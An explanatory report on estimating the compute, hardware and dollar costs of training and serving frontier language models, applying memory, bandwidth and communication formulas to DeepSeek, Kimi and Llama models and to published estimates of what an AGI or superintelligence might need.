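# Estimating what frontier AI models cost to train and run, and what AGI and superintelligence might cost

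## What is being estimated

Frontier AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, are among the most capable AI systems at a given time. Building and running them takes compute, which means specialised chips, the data centres that house the chips and the electricity that powers them. Compute is Anthropic's largest expense. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, the company's compute bill, including infrastructure, was $8.95 billion for January to June 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion for the same months in 2025. The figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026, before offering shares to the public.

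Forecasters want cost figures for existing models, and also for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, which have no agreed measure. Here, AGI means a system that does most cognitive work about as well as a skilled person. Superintelligence means a system well beyond the best humans, or beyond large organisations of humans, at nearly all cognitive work. Estimates for either usually scale up from the hardware that current models need, so the calculations for current models come first.

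### Parameters, tokens, FLOP and memory

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input to predict what comes next. Input and output are divided into tokens, which are small units of text, code or images. A token of English text is often a little shorter than a word. Training finds good values for the parameters, mostly by having the model predict enormous amounts of existing text and adjusting the parameters after each batch of errors. Inference is the use of the model after training, when the parameters stay fixed.

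Take a small model with 10 billion parameters, which its developers train on 1 trillion tokens. The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Producing or processing one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6 per parameter per token, because working out how each parameter should change costs roughly twice as much as making the prediction. The whole training run therefore takes

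6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

An answer of 500 tokens takes 2 × 10 billion × 500 = 10^13 FLOP, six billion times less than training. If the model becomes popular enough to produce six billion such answers, inference will have used as much compute as training.

The chips that do this work are mostly GPUs, processors that perform many operations in parallel. Many estimates count in H100s, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022 and has since superseded. An H100 has an advertised speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers (the number of bits sets how precisely the chip stores each value). Real workloads achieve only a fraction of that speed, called the utilization. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, gives a rule of thumb in *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform* that one H100 does about 10^21 FLOP a month at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision.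 At that rate, the example run needs 60 H100s for a month, or one H100 for five years.

A GPU needs enough memory as well as speed. The model's parameters must sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to the chip, and an H100 has 80 GB of it. A 16-bit number occupies two bytes, so the example model's 10 billion parameters take up 20 GB and fit on one GPU. A model a hundred times larger would take up 2,000 GB and need at least 25 H100s. Each conversation also needs some of the remaining memory for its KV cache, a working memory that grows with the length of the text.

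Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. If the example model used 2 billion of its 10 billion parameters for each token, training would take a fifth of the compute, or 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The model would still need 20 GB of memory, because the next token may use any of the other parameters. An estimate of training compute should therefore use the active parameters, and an estimate of how many GPUs can hold the model should use the total.

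### Four things that "cost" can mean

Suppose that an H100 costs $25,000 to buy and $2 an hour to rent. These round numbers are illustrative, but they are enough to distinguish four quantities that people routinely report under one name.

| What the cost covers | The 10-billion-parameter example |
| --- | --- |
| Buying the hardware: 60 H100s | $1.5 million |
| Renting that hardware for the final training run: one month | about $88,000 |
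| Paying for all the research compute behind the model, if experiments and failures used three times as much as the final run | about $350,000 |
| Serving the model from one H100 around the clock | about $1,460 a month |

The purchase price of the 60 chips is 17 times the price of renting them for the month. Adding the two prices would count the chips twice, because the owner recovers the purchase price through the rent. Three years of continuous rental at $2 an hour bring in about $52,600 per GPU, which has to cover the chip, the building, the networking and the power. The rental price is the right measure of what a training run used up. The purchase price is closer to what somebody must finance before the run can begin, and the buyer still has the chips after the month is over.

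At frontier scale, the difference between buying and renting is less clear. Anyone can rent 60 GPUs for a month, but a company that wants hundreds of thousands of them together will usually have to commit for years. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists Anthropic's contracts, some of which resemble purchases except that Anthropic doesn't own the hardware. For example, it owes Google at least $114.5 billion between April 2026 and July 2033 for access to TPUs, Google's own AI chips, whether or not it uses them. Other contracts are much easier to end. Anthropic and SpaceXAI can each cancel their deal for Nvidia GPUs, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods have passed.

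The cost of research is the hardest to estimate. The final training run is the run, or set of runs, that produces the released model. Before it, developers train smaller models to compare designs, test mixtures of data, and abandon some attempts partway through. The search multiplier is the total compute divided by the compute of the final run. It is 4 in the example because three units of trial and error preceded a final run of one unit. The multiplier can't be worked out from the finished model, since two companies could release identical models after identical final runs even if one had spent ten times as much as the other on developing its model.

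Unlike the other three, serving has no natural end. Its cost grows with the number of users and the length of the outputs they request, and it continues until the company withdraws the model. A total for serving therefore means little without a stated period and level of use.

Company accounts only partly match these categories. According to Tom's Hardware's breakdown of the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion of its $8.95 billion compute bill on serving paying customers. The outlet estimates that free access to Claude took at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Outsiders therefore know roughly what serving costs the company as a whole, but not what it costs for any one model. They cannot isolate the cost of final training runs, because the $5.93 billion also covers experiments, failures and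 internal use. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. Dividing $5.93 billion by the number of models released in those six months would not give the cost of training a model in any of the senses above.

Headline figures for future spending measure something different again. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives one total for the company's plans. Tom's Hardware gets roughly $800 billion by adding up the deals listed in the prospectus, some of which run to 2036. That sum mixes guaranteed minimums with upper limits and with the outlet's own treatment of estimates, including $125–150 billion for TPUs due between 2028 and 2031. These totals depend heavily on which contracts the writer includes. They cover capacity that Anthropic has arranged for all its future research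 and customers, and most of the money is not yet spent.

### Two things that "instance" can mean

A similar ambiguity affects counts of how many copies of a model could run, and here the errors can be larger.

To produce a token, a GPU has to read the model's active weights from memory. Reading them takes about as long for one conversation as for several dozen, so operators serve conversations in groups. In the example, the weights take 20 GB of the H100's 80 GB. If each conversation's KV cache takes 1 GB and nothing else needs the space, the remaining 60 GB can hold 60 conversations at once.

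That setup could be counted as one instance or sixty. An engineer who starts and stops the software would probably count one serving unit, which is the group of GPUs that holds one set of weights and answers many conversations at once. Here the group is a single GPU, but a large model needs many. Somebody interested in how much work the model can do would count sixty sessions, meaning single conversations or single working agents. At the rental price above, the serving unit costs $1,460 a month and each session about $24.

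The gap is wider for larger models. Suppose a model needs 100 GPUs per serving unit and each unit handles 1,000 sessions. Two forecasters who agree on these facts could report that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs runs 1,000 instances or a million, depending on whether they count serving units or sessions. A reader who takes the first forecaster's 100 GPUs per instance and treats each instance as one artificial worker would underestimate the workforce by a factor of 1,000.

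Sessions are the better guide to how much labour an AI system could supply, although a session is not equivalent to a worker, since it may write far faster than a person and can run all night. Serving units matter when estimating the minimum hardware needed to run the model. A thief who copied the weights of that large model would need roughly the full 100 GPUs to hold even one conversation at normal speed, because the first session requires the whole set of weights, which later sessions can then share.

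### The exchange on LessWrong

Commenters on LessWrong used several of these quantities without distinguishing them in a December 2023 argument about whether shutting down OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic would delay AGI by much. One anonymous commenter thought that hardware mattered more than the people at those companies, and suggested that high-end AI might underwhelm because it takes too much hardware to find and run. This commenter claimed that a machine equivalent to a human brain might need 800 H100s, chiefly for their memory; that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take $4.1 billion in GPUs alone; and that superintelligence might need orders of magnitude more compute to train, with further orders of magnitude used on failed architectures before someone finds one that works. Another commenter replied that the training figure was too high, since a developer does not have to buy the GPUs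 outright or finish in a month, and expected the first human-level system to leave a lot of room for more efficient ones.

In the terms above, the 800 H100s most naturally describe a serving unit, the $4.1 billion is a purchase price, and the claim about failed architectures is about the search multiplier. Any one of these claims can be badly wrong even if the others are right.

### What depends on the answers

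Cost most directly affects who can build such systems. A fair number of companies and governments could fund a project costing a few billion dollars, but one costing several hundred billion is on the scale of Anthropic's entire compute plans for years ahead, by either total. The amount companies spend is also growing quickly. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and spending, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. That is growth of about four times a year, compared with three times a year at OpenAI. While that pace lasts, an estimate that is ten times too high puts the date at which a company can afford the project less than two years too late. An estimate that is a thousand times too high,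 which is easy to reach by combining a purchase price with a guessed search multiplier, puts the date about five years too late, and this assumes that growth continues through sums no company has yet spent.

How many copies of a model could run depends on the cost of serving it, and also on the cost of training it, because the same chips can do both. On the day the example model's training ends, its developers have 60 H100s free. Each can serve 60 sessions, so they could start 3,600 sessions without buying anything. If AGI is expensive to train and cheap to serve, the first organisation to build it would have a large workforce almost immediately. If a single session needed a large share of the training cluster, the organisation would have only a few expensive experts, and using them for ordinary work might cost more than the work is worth.

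Some of those sessions could go to designing the next model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research to build their successors. How soon a stronger successor could follow depends on what accounts for most of its cost. If it mainly needs a bigger final run, it has to wait for chips, and Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic buys its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. If most of the cost is trying designs that fail, the wait depends on how much compute each trial takes and whether AI systems can pick better trials than people do. If the successor needs only better ideas on the same hardware, the supply of chips would not delay it.

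## Counting the GPUs that hold and serve one model

A model needs at least enough GPUs to hold its weights. Operators usually give it more, because a model that barely fits in memory generates text slowly and leaves little room for conversations. Making a realistic count takes four steps: calculating the memory for the weights, the memory for the KV caches, the time the GPUs spend reading that memory, and the time they spend passing results to each other.

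### Memory for the weights

The floor is

minimum GPUs = total parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ HBM per GPU,

rounded up to a whole GPU. A model with one trillion parameters needs 25 H100s at 16 bits. Operators often round the weights to fewer bits before serving a model. At 8 bits the same model needs 13 H100s, and at 4 bits it needs 7. Coarser rounding can cost some accuracy, though less if the developer trained the model at low precision in the first place.

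DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from Moonshot AI, has about 2.8 trillion, according to *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026).

| Total parameters | H100s at 4 bits | at 8 bits | at 16 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek-V3) | 5 | 9 | 17 |
| 1 trillion | 7 | 13 | 25 |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 18 | 35 | 70 |
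| 10 trillion | 63 | 125 | 250 |

Both of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download the parameters and count them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their flagship models. Guesses of several trillion parameters are only rumours. Some are based on the memory of the hardware that a company appears to use, so putting them into the formula to estimate hardware would be circular.

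### Memory for conversations

A language model computes each new token from all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating most of that work, the GPUs keep some numbers for every earlier token at every layer (the layers are the stages that a token passes through in turn). These numbers make up the KV cache, and for one conversation it takes

numbers kept per token per layer × layers × bytes per number × tokens of text.

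DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 61 layers, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). For each token, every layer stores 512 numbers that summarise the token and 64 that encode its position. At two bytes per number, this takes (512 + 64) × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes, or about 70 KB per token. A conversation at the model's maximum length of 128,000 tokens takes about 9 GB.

DeepSeek designed this cache to be small. Attention, the part of each layer that draws on earlier tokens, has 128 heads in DeepSeek-V3. A standard design would store two sets of 128 numbers per head, or 32,768 numbers per layer instead of 576. The long conversation would then take up 512 GB, about three quarters as much as the weights, and the minimum for running the model at 8 bits would rise from 9 H100s to 15. The compressed cache keeps the minimum at 9 because it fits in the 49 GB that the weights leave free.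 *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model that reduces the cache further by sharing part of it between layers and storing the main part at 4 bits.

So a forecaster can't estimate how much memory a conversation needs from its length alone. For conversations of the same length, two models of the same size can differ in memory use by a factor of 50 or more, depending on their architecture.

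### How fast the GPUs can read

An H100 can read its memory at about 3.3 TB per second, and for each new token it has to read every weight that the token uses. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, builds a model of serving speed on this constraint. Take a dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every token, on a single GPU. The time per token is the larger of

bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth

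and

2 × parameters × number of conversations ÷ arithmetic speed.

Only the larger term counts because the GPU can read and calculate at the same time.

The 10-billion-parameter model from the earlier example has 20 GB of weights, which an H100 reads in 6 milliseconds. That caps each conversation at about 165 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one conversation takes only 0.02 milliseconds, so the GPU's processors sit idle for almost all of that time. More conversations can use the same reading of the weights without slowing each other down until the two terms are equal, which happens at

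bytes per parameter × arithmetic speed ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth),

or about 300 conversations on an H100, provided the KV caches fit and are short enough to ignore. Beyond that number, every conversation gets slower and the cost per token stops falling. In practice the figures are a bit worse. Erdil assumes that real workloads reach 75% of the advertised bandwidth and 70% of the advertised arithmetic speed.

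The same reasoning shows why the memory floor is a poor guide to how many GPUs operators use. Reading all of an H100's memory takes 24 milliseconds, so a dense model that fills its H100s writes at most about 41 tokens per second, however many GPUs it occupies. An operator who wants it to write faster has to spread the weights over more GPUs, which also frees up memory. Erdil concludes that efficient setups on Nvidia hardware are rarely short of memory capacity.

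Mixture-of-experts models complicate the reading step. The parameters that a token can skip sit in separate blocks, called experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in most layers and picks 8 for each token, besides one that every token uses. A single conversation reads 1/32 of these experts at each step. Different conversations need different experts, though, and if their tokens choose at random, Erdil's formula for the share of experts that the GPUs must read is

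1 − (1 − 1/32)^(number of conversations).

The share of experts read at each step is 27% for 10 conversations, 87% for 64 and 96% for 100. A busy mixture-of-experts model therefore saves arithmetic but, like a dense model, reads nearly all of its weights at each step. It also uses each expert's weights for fewer tokens per read. With 300 conversations, a dense model uses every weight it reads 300 times, while an expert in DeepSeek-V3 handles only about nine tokens. Giving each expert 300 tokens would take roughly 9,600 simultaneous conversations.

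### Splitting a model across GPUs

The time GPUs take to exchange results limits how fast operators can make a model. Because of it, doubling the number of GPUs cuts the time per token by less than half. In tensor parallelism, the standard way of splitting a dense model, each GPU holds a slice of every layer's weights and computes part of the result. The GPUs then have to add up their parts before the next step can begin. Erdil counts four such sums per layer, so a model with 80 layers needs 320 sums for every token, one after another.

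Each sum takes longer when more GPUs take part. In the simple version of Erdil's model, n GPUs need 2 × (√n − 1) microseconds per sum, while the time to read the weights is inversely proportional to n. The model therefore runs fastest at some intermediate number of GPUs. For Llama 3 70B, a dense model from Meta with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, Erdil puts that number at 26 H100s. The other rows below come from the same formula, at 16-bit precision.

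| H100s | Reading weights, per token | Exchanging results, per token | Tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (the memory floor) | 21.2 ms | 0.3 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

Increasing the number of GPUs from 2 to 8 more than triples the model's speed, but increasing it from 26 to 100 makes the model slower. Even an operator with unlimited money would therefore use well under 100.

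The full version of the model replaces the rough formula with figures from Nvidia's communication software, which distinguish between GPUs in the same server and GPUs in different servers. An H100 server contains 8 GPUs joined by fast links. Each sum has a fixed delay of 6.8 microseconds, plus 1.2 microseconds for each additional GPU in the same server and 10 microseconds for each doubling of the number of servers. An extra 10 microseconds on each of Llama's 320 sums adds 3.2 milliseconds per token, which is more than half the total time the fastest setup in the table takes. The links between servers also carry less data, 50 GB per second for each GPU compared with 450 GB per second inside a server. This matters more with many conversations, because they share one reading of the weights but each adds its own data to the traffic.

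Nvidia's GB200 rack joins 72 GPUs with fast links and has 13.4 TB of HBM, compared with 640 GB in an H100 server. A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits fits in one H100 server with one GPU to spare. At 8 bits it needs a second server and must use the slower links between servers. A 10-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits would need eight H100 servers but less than 40% of the memory in one GB200 rack. Using the rack takes fewer GPUs and avoids sending data over the slower links for every token.

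Measured speeds give these formulas some support. For Llama 3 70B, the fastest provider on Nvidia hardware offered about 150 tokens per second, which is plausible against a ceiling of 234. The simple model also predicts that a dense model's minimum time per token grows roughly with the square root of its size. This agrees well with Google's figures for its PaLM models, which took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The full model did less well at first, because no setup it allowed for Llama 3 70B could match the best combination of speed and price on the market. It matched that combination after Erdil added speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. These comparisons involve dense models of at most 540 billion parameters, so predictions for much larger mixture-of-experts models are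 less well supported.

### Why DeepSeek uses hundreds of GPUs for a model that fits on nine

At 8 bits, DeepSeek-V3 fits on nine GPUs with 80 GB each, but DeepSeek describes a minimum unit of 320 GPUs for writing output. These are H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for export to China, with the same memory but slower links between GPUs. DeepSeek uses separate units of 32 GPUs to read prompts, a step it calls prefilling, so a complete service on this plan needs at least 352 GPUs.

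DeepSeek separates prompt processing from output generation because they use the hardware differently. All the tokens of a prompt are available at once, so the GPUs can process thousands of them each time they read the weights, and their speed is limited by how fast they can do arithmetic. Output tokens are generated one at a time in each conversation, so the GPUs spend most of their time reading memory.

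A writing unit has 320 GPUs because each GPU holds just one expert from each layer. The 256 ordinary experts take 256 GPUs, and the other 64 hold the expert that every token uses and extra copies of the busiest ones. Based on the dimensions in the technical report, each expert has about 44 million parameters, so one from each of the 58 layers that have experts takes up 2.6 GB in total. An H800 can read that in under a millisecond, while reading its entire memory, if full, would take 24 milliseconds. Each GPU also has attention weights to read, but DeepSeek splits those across groups of four GPUs.

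That layout is only efficient with a lot of traffic. DeepSeek reports up to about 256 tokens per expert at each step. With 8 of 256 experts active per token, that means around 8,000 tokens in progress across the unit, which must also store their KV caches. The unit has 25.6 TB of memory, and one copy of the weights takes less than 3% of it. Even with the duplicated parts, most of the memory is free for KV caches.

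Splitting by experts also keeps communication manageable. A GPU sends each token's data to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts and gets the results back. The amount of data depends mainly on how many experts the token uses, so according to Erdil it hardly grows once there are more GPUs than active experts. This is why DeepSeek can run one unit across 40 servers joined by relatively slow links, which would work badly for a dense model. Because of the slow links, though, DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to experts on at most four servers. DeepSeek dropped this limit for the successor described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), after reworking how it spreads the model over GPUs.

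"Minimum" here means the smallest unit in DeepSeek's chosen design. Others have arrived at very different numbers for the same model or one with nearly the same dimensions.

| GPUs | Where the number comes from |
| --- | --- |
| 9 | Memory floor at 8 bits, 80 GB per GPU |
| 14 | Erdil's model: fastest possible output for one conversation |
| 16 | A cluster of two H20 servers, for a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 |
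| 54 | Erdil's model: best trade-off between speed and price |
| 144 | A later description of DeepSeek's own service |
| 320 | DeepSeek's technical report |

The row for 16 GPUs comes from *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), which analyses the model on H20s, another GPU for the Chinese market that is much slower at arithmetic. The example has 64 conversations of 8,192 tokens each. At 70 KB per token, their caches take up about 37 GB, compared with 671 GB for the weights. At this scale the GPUs spend most of their time reading weights for relatively few users, which is the waste that DeepSeek's layout avoids. The analysis uses communication speeds measured on the cluster but takes the GPUs' own speeds from their data sheets, so its time per token is a lower limit, not a measurement of a running service.

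The figure of 144 GPUs appears in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on a rival hardware system. It describes DeepSeek's writing units as having 18 servers, with two ordinary experts and a copy of the shared one on each GPU. If both descriptions are right, DeepSeek cut the number of GPUs in each unit by more than half without changing the model or the type of GPU.

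Erdil's count of 54 GPUs is lower mainly because the calculation favors fast delivery. It finds the setup customers would prefer if a token's value rose with the third or fourth power of delivery speed (the paper's text gives an exponent of about 3, and the table caption gives 4). That setup handles 247 conversations at once, so each expert processes about eight tokens per step, while each of DeepSeek's may process up to 256. With so few tokens sharing each read of an expert's weights, there is little reason to spread the experts over hundreds of GPUs.

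Engineers can also redesign the model to suit a smaller unit. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) presents a model whose writing unit needs 32 GPUs. Its developers reached that number by putting attention and experts on separate groups of GPUs, so that they can size each group independently. They compare their 32 with DeepSeek's 320, which is ten times as many. The 144 in the Huawei paper is only 4.5 times as many, and the two models also differ.

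The right row for a forecaster depends on the question. Someone who has a copy of DeepSeek-V3 and wants to run it needs 9 to 16 GPUs. A company with millions of users would choose to use hundreds, but that doesn't mean the model needs that many to run.

### Two larger open models from 2026

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores far more parameters than it uses for any one token. It has 552 billion in its main network and another 196 billion in a component called Engram, but it uses only 8 billion for each token of the prompt and 16 billion for each token it writes. Holding all 748 billion parameters at 8 bits would take ten H100s, or seven if Engram can sit in ordinary memory outside the GPUs. Either number is close to the minimum for DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and so does more than twice as much arithmetic for each token it writes.

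Kimi K3 is about four times larger than either DeepSeek model. Holding it at 4 bits takes at least 18 H100s, which means three servers, or about a tenth of the memory of one GB200 rack. It has 896 experts per layer and uses 16 of them for each token. Copying DeepSeek's layout of one expert per GPU would take at least 896 GPUs for a single unit. An operator could instead put eight experts on each GPU, which would reduce the minimum to 112.

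*Joint Effects* gives some idea of how much time communication might take at this size, although its figures come from simulations, not a running service. It covers 192 configurations of Kimi K3, with six ways of wiring the servers, four ways of dividing the model, and several methods of managing traffic. The average run took 1.29 seconds. Computation took 0.14 seconds of that, and communication accounted for 89%. The best configuration finished in 0.23 seconds and the worst in 3.55, so an operator who chose well would lose far less time to communication than the average suggests. This fifteenfold spread for the same model also means that the number of GPUs alone is a poor guide to how fast a unit will be.

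### The 800-H100 brain

The LessWrong commenter who put a "human brain equivalent machine" on 800 H100s chose that number for the GPUs' total memory, so the estimate belongs to the first step of the procedure. Those GPUs have 64 TB of HBM, which would hold 64 trillion parameters at 8 bits, about 23 times as many as Kimi K3 has. Five GB200 racks, with 360 GPUs in total and 13.4 TB per rack, have at least as much memory.

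The commenter did not show where the number came from. A comment under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) gives nearly the same total based on the number of connections in the brain, though nothing links the two comments. The estimate assumes 68 billion neurons (the usual count is nearer 86 billion), with 1,000 connections each and one byte per connection. That comes to 68 TB, which the commenter converts, with generous rounding, into 960 A100s, an older Nvidia GPU. The same comment estimates that 17 H100s would be enough for the arithmetic alone, so nearly all of the hardware in the estimate is there to store connections.

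The 800-H100 comment also covers whether an equivalent system could ever fit on an RTX 2070, a gaming card with 8 GB of memory, but its calculations use inconsistent GPU counts. The memory would have to shrink from 64 TB to 8 GB, a factor of 8,000, which is correct for 800 GPUs. For arithmetic, the comment goes from 316,640 trillion operations per second to 60 trillion, a factor of about 5,300, but the first figure is the advertised speed of 80 H100s, as the comment notes in brackets. With 800, the factor would be 53,000, and arithmetic would replace memory as the bigger obstacle. The commenter may have meant 80, given how few GPUs the brain estimate needs for arithmetic, but doesn't explain the choice. The speed per GPU is also the one Nvidia quotes for networks with many weights set to zero, and it is about half as high for ordinary networks.

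The commenter also doubted that even 800 H100s could respond quickly enough to control a robot. Erdil's full model gives a rough estimate of the speed of a dense 100-layer network that fills all 800 GPUs and serves one conversation. Each step would take about 32 milliseconds to read the weights at realistic bandwidth and about 18 more for exchanges between GPUs, so the network would run around 20 steps per second. That is slow for fine motor control but faster than a person speaks. A mixture-of-experts design would run faster because it would read only part of its weights. This estimate applies the formulas far beyond the models Erdil tested them on, but it suggests that speed alone doesn't rule out such a machine.

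The estimate's weak point is the assumption that an AGI needs one stored number for every connection in a brain. If it needs only a thousandth as many, one H100 would be enough instead of 800.

### Byrnes's case for a single gaming card

Steven Byrnes, who works on AGI safety, thinks it is probably wrong by about that much or more. In January 2023 he gave a 75% chance that one RTX 4090, the best gaming card of the time, would be enough to run a human-level AGI at human speed. By "human-level" he means a demanding standard, a system that can do science as well as John von Neumann. He also allows generous time for improvement, since his estimate is for the hardware needed about three years after researchers widely know how to build such a system.

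Byrnes treats the brain as an upper limit and estimates its arithmetic and memory separately. For arithmetic, he starts from Joe Carlsmith's report, which estimates that the brain sends 10^13 to 10^15 signals through its connections each second. He lowers the top of that range to 10^14 and allows one FLOP per signal, because an AGI would only need to run the brain's algorithm, not simulate its cells. The result, 10^14 FLOP per second, is close to the 8.3 × 10^13 that an RTX 4090 can do.

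Byrnes departs from the 800-H100 figure in his estimate of memory. He guesses that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge a language model has, such as vocabulary and facts about the world. He also guesses that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would compress to 100 GB and holds a hundred times more of this knowledge than any person. A person's share would then take up 1 GB, and the whole cortex would store 10 GB. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, so each would store about a thousandth of a bit on average. Byrnes suggests that most connections exist to do calculations, and that a piece of knowledge needs many connections because it is used in many calculations. An RTX 4090 reads 1,000 GB per second, so it could read all 10 GB a hundred times a second.

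In June 2024 Byrnes raised his upper limit from 10 GB to 100 GB, after a reader pointed him to Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised about 9,000 books nearly word for word. He kept the 75% figure, explaining that his other guesses had enough slack. But an RTX 4090 has only 24 GB of memory. If an AGI needed 100 GB, holding it would take five of these cards or two H100s, and one 4090 has enough bandwidth to read all 100 GB only ten times per second. The conclusion now depends on the true figure being well below the limit, or on most of the knowledge being unused at any moment, which Byrnes thinks is likely.

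Commenters raised two other objections to the estimate. One argued that a GPU reaches its advertised speed only when it can use each weight many times per reading from memory. A single brain-like network would use each weight about once per reading, so 10^14 operations per second would need around 10^14 bytes per second of memory bandwidth, or 100 RTX 4090s. That is equivalent to about 30 H100s, and Erdil's formula for a single conversation includes the same constraint. The commenter added that compressing the network to save memory would make it slower to run. Operators of today's models reduce the bandwidth needed per conversation by letting hundreds of conversations share one reading. That may not work for the kind of AGI Byrnes expects, which keeps updating its weights as it learns, because copies with different experiences would soon have different weights.

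Another commenter objected that Byrnes assumes what he needs to prove. The commenter argued that if a 2022 language model already holds more knowledge than a person yet falls short of human ability, human ability may need more capacity than the knowledge takes up. Byrnes replied that the difference lies in how people learn and reason, not how much they store. In the 2024 update, he accepted that spare capacity helps a system learn, but he expects that running the system won't require most of it. Byrnes calls all of these numbers rough estimates, and none comes from a measurement of how much information a brain holds.

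He also lists ways he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers miss some important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with scale. Another is that counting connections was right after all and an AGI needs 10 to 100 TB, or 125 to 1,250 H100s, a range that includes the 800.

In the original LessWrong thread, the 800-H100 commenter had counted about a factor of 100 in possible savings from lower precision and from leaving out unneeded connections, far less than the 8,000 required to fit an RTX 2070. The other commenter replied, without relying on any estimate of the brain, that such limits apply to one fixed computation, whereas AGI is a level of competence that many different designs might reach. For example, networks with 50 million parameters play Go well, while language models with 400 billion imitate human players badly.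 That gap is also a factor of 8,000, though Go requires far narrower competence than any definition of AGI. The commenter expected people to build the first AGI hastily and inefficiently, and AGIs to develop the gaming-card version later, after the equivalent of centuries of work on the theory. If so, the first AGI could need 800 H100s even if a later one runs on an RTX 2070, and a budget for the first has to pay for the inefficient design.

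## Turning hardware into dollars, users and copies

A serving unit costs the same to rent for an hour whether it writes ten tokens or ten million. The cost of a token therefore depends on how busy the unit is:

cost per million tokens = GPUs × hourly rate × 1,000,000 ÷ tokens written per hour.

The 10-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples can run on one H100 at $2 an hour. With one conversation, the GPU reads 21 GB of weights and cache for each token, so it generates 157 tokens per second at $3.54 per million. With 60 conversations, which fill its memory, each one slows to 41 tokens per second. Together they produce about 2,500 tokens per second because they share each reading of the weights, a technique called batching, and the cost falls to $0.22 per million. Batching makes each token 16 times cheaper here, but each user waits about four times as long.

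The $2 hourly rate is a convention rather than a 2026 market price. Erdil assumed it for H100s in 2025, and DeepSeek assumed it for H800s. Costs scale in proportion to the rate, so at $3 an hour every cost would be 50% higher.

### What speed costs

An operator can also run a model faster by spreading it over more GPUs. Erdil's simple formula gives these costs per million tokens for Llama 3 70B, assuming that H100s reach their advertised speeds and that conversations are short enough to ignore their caches.

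| Conversations at once | 8 H100s (155 tokens per second each) | 26 H100s (234 tokens per second each) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $29 | $61 |
| 20 | $1.44 | $3.07 |
| 300 | $0.10 | $0.20 |

Choosing the faster setup doubles the cost per token. Erdil shows that, for large dense models, even the fastest possible setup costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest. The number of customers matters far more, since serving one instead of 300 multiplies the cost per token by 300. A hospital that ran a private copy for 20 doctors would pay about 15 times as much per token as a company that kept the same GPUs fully loaded.

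Market prices suggest that few providers fill their units. The fastest provider on Nvidia hardware charged 90 cents per million tokens for Llama 3 70B. Erdil estimates that providers charged less than twice what they paid in rent, which would put this provider's rent at 45 cents or more per million tokens. In the simple formula, rent that high means either that at most 64 conversations shared 8 GPUs or that the hardware ran well below its advertised speed.

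Because speed and cost trade off, a piece of hardware has no single price per token. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, which accompany a public set of serving benchmarks, plot total throughput against "interactivity", the speed each user gets.

### A trillion-parameter model on one rack

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) works out how one GB200 rack would perform running Kimi K2.6. K2.6 was then the most capable open model on Epoch AI's index, though Moonshot AI has since released the larger Kimi K3. It has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up 500 GB, a small part of the rack's 13.4 TB of memory.

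In the main example, each request has 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write. Suppose the rack handles B requests together. Reading the prompts takes about 1 millisecond of arithmetic per request. Writing the answers requires 1,000 passes through the weights, which take 868 milliseconds in total however many requests share them. Each request adds 0.5 milliseconds for reading its cache and another 0.5 for arithmetic. (Epoch AI puts that last number at 0.3 in one place but uses 0.5 in the final formula.)

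While the rack waits for its memory during writing, its processors can start on the next prompts. The batch therefore takes the longer of the two totals:

time in milliseconds = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B).

With 100 requests, the rack takes 919 milliseconds and writes about 109,000 tokens per second. With 869 requests, the two totals are equal and the rate reaches 667,000. More requests after that only make each user wait longer.

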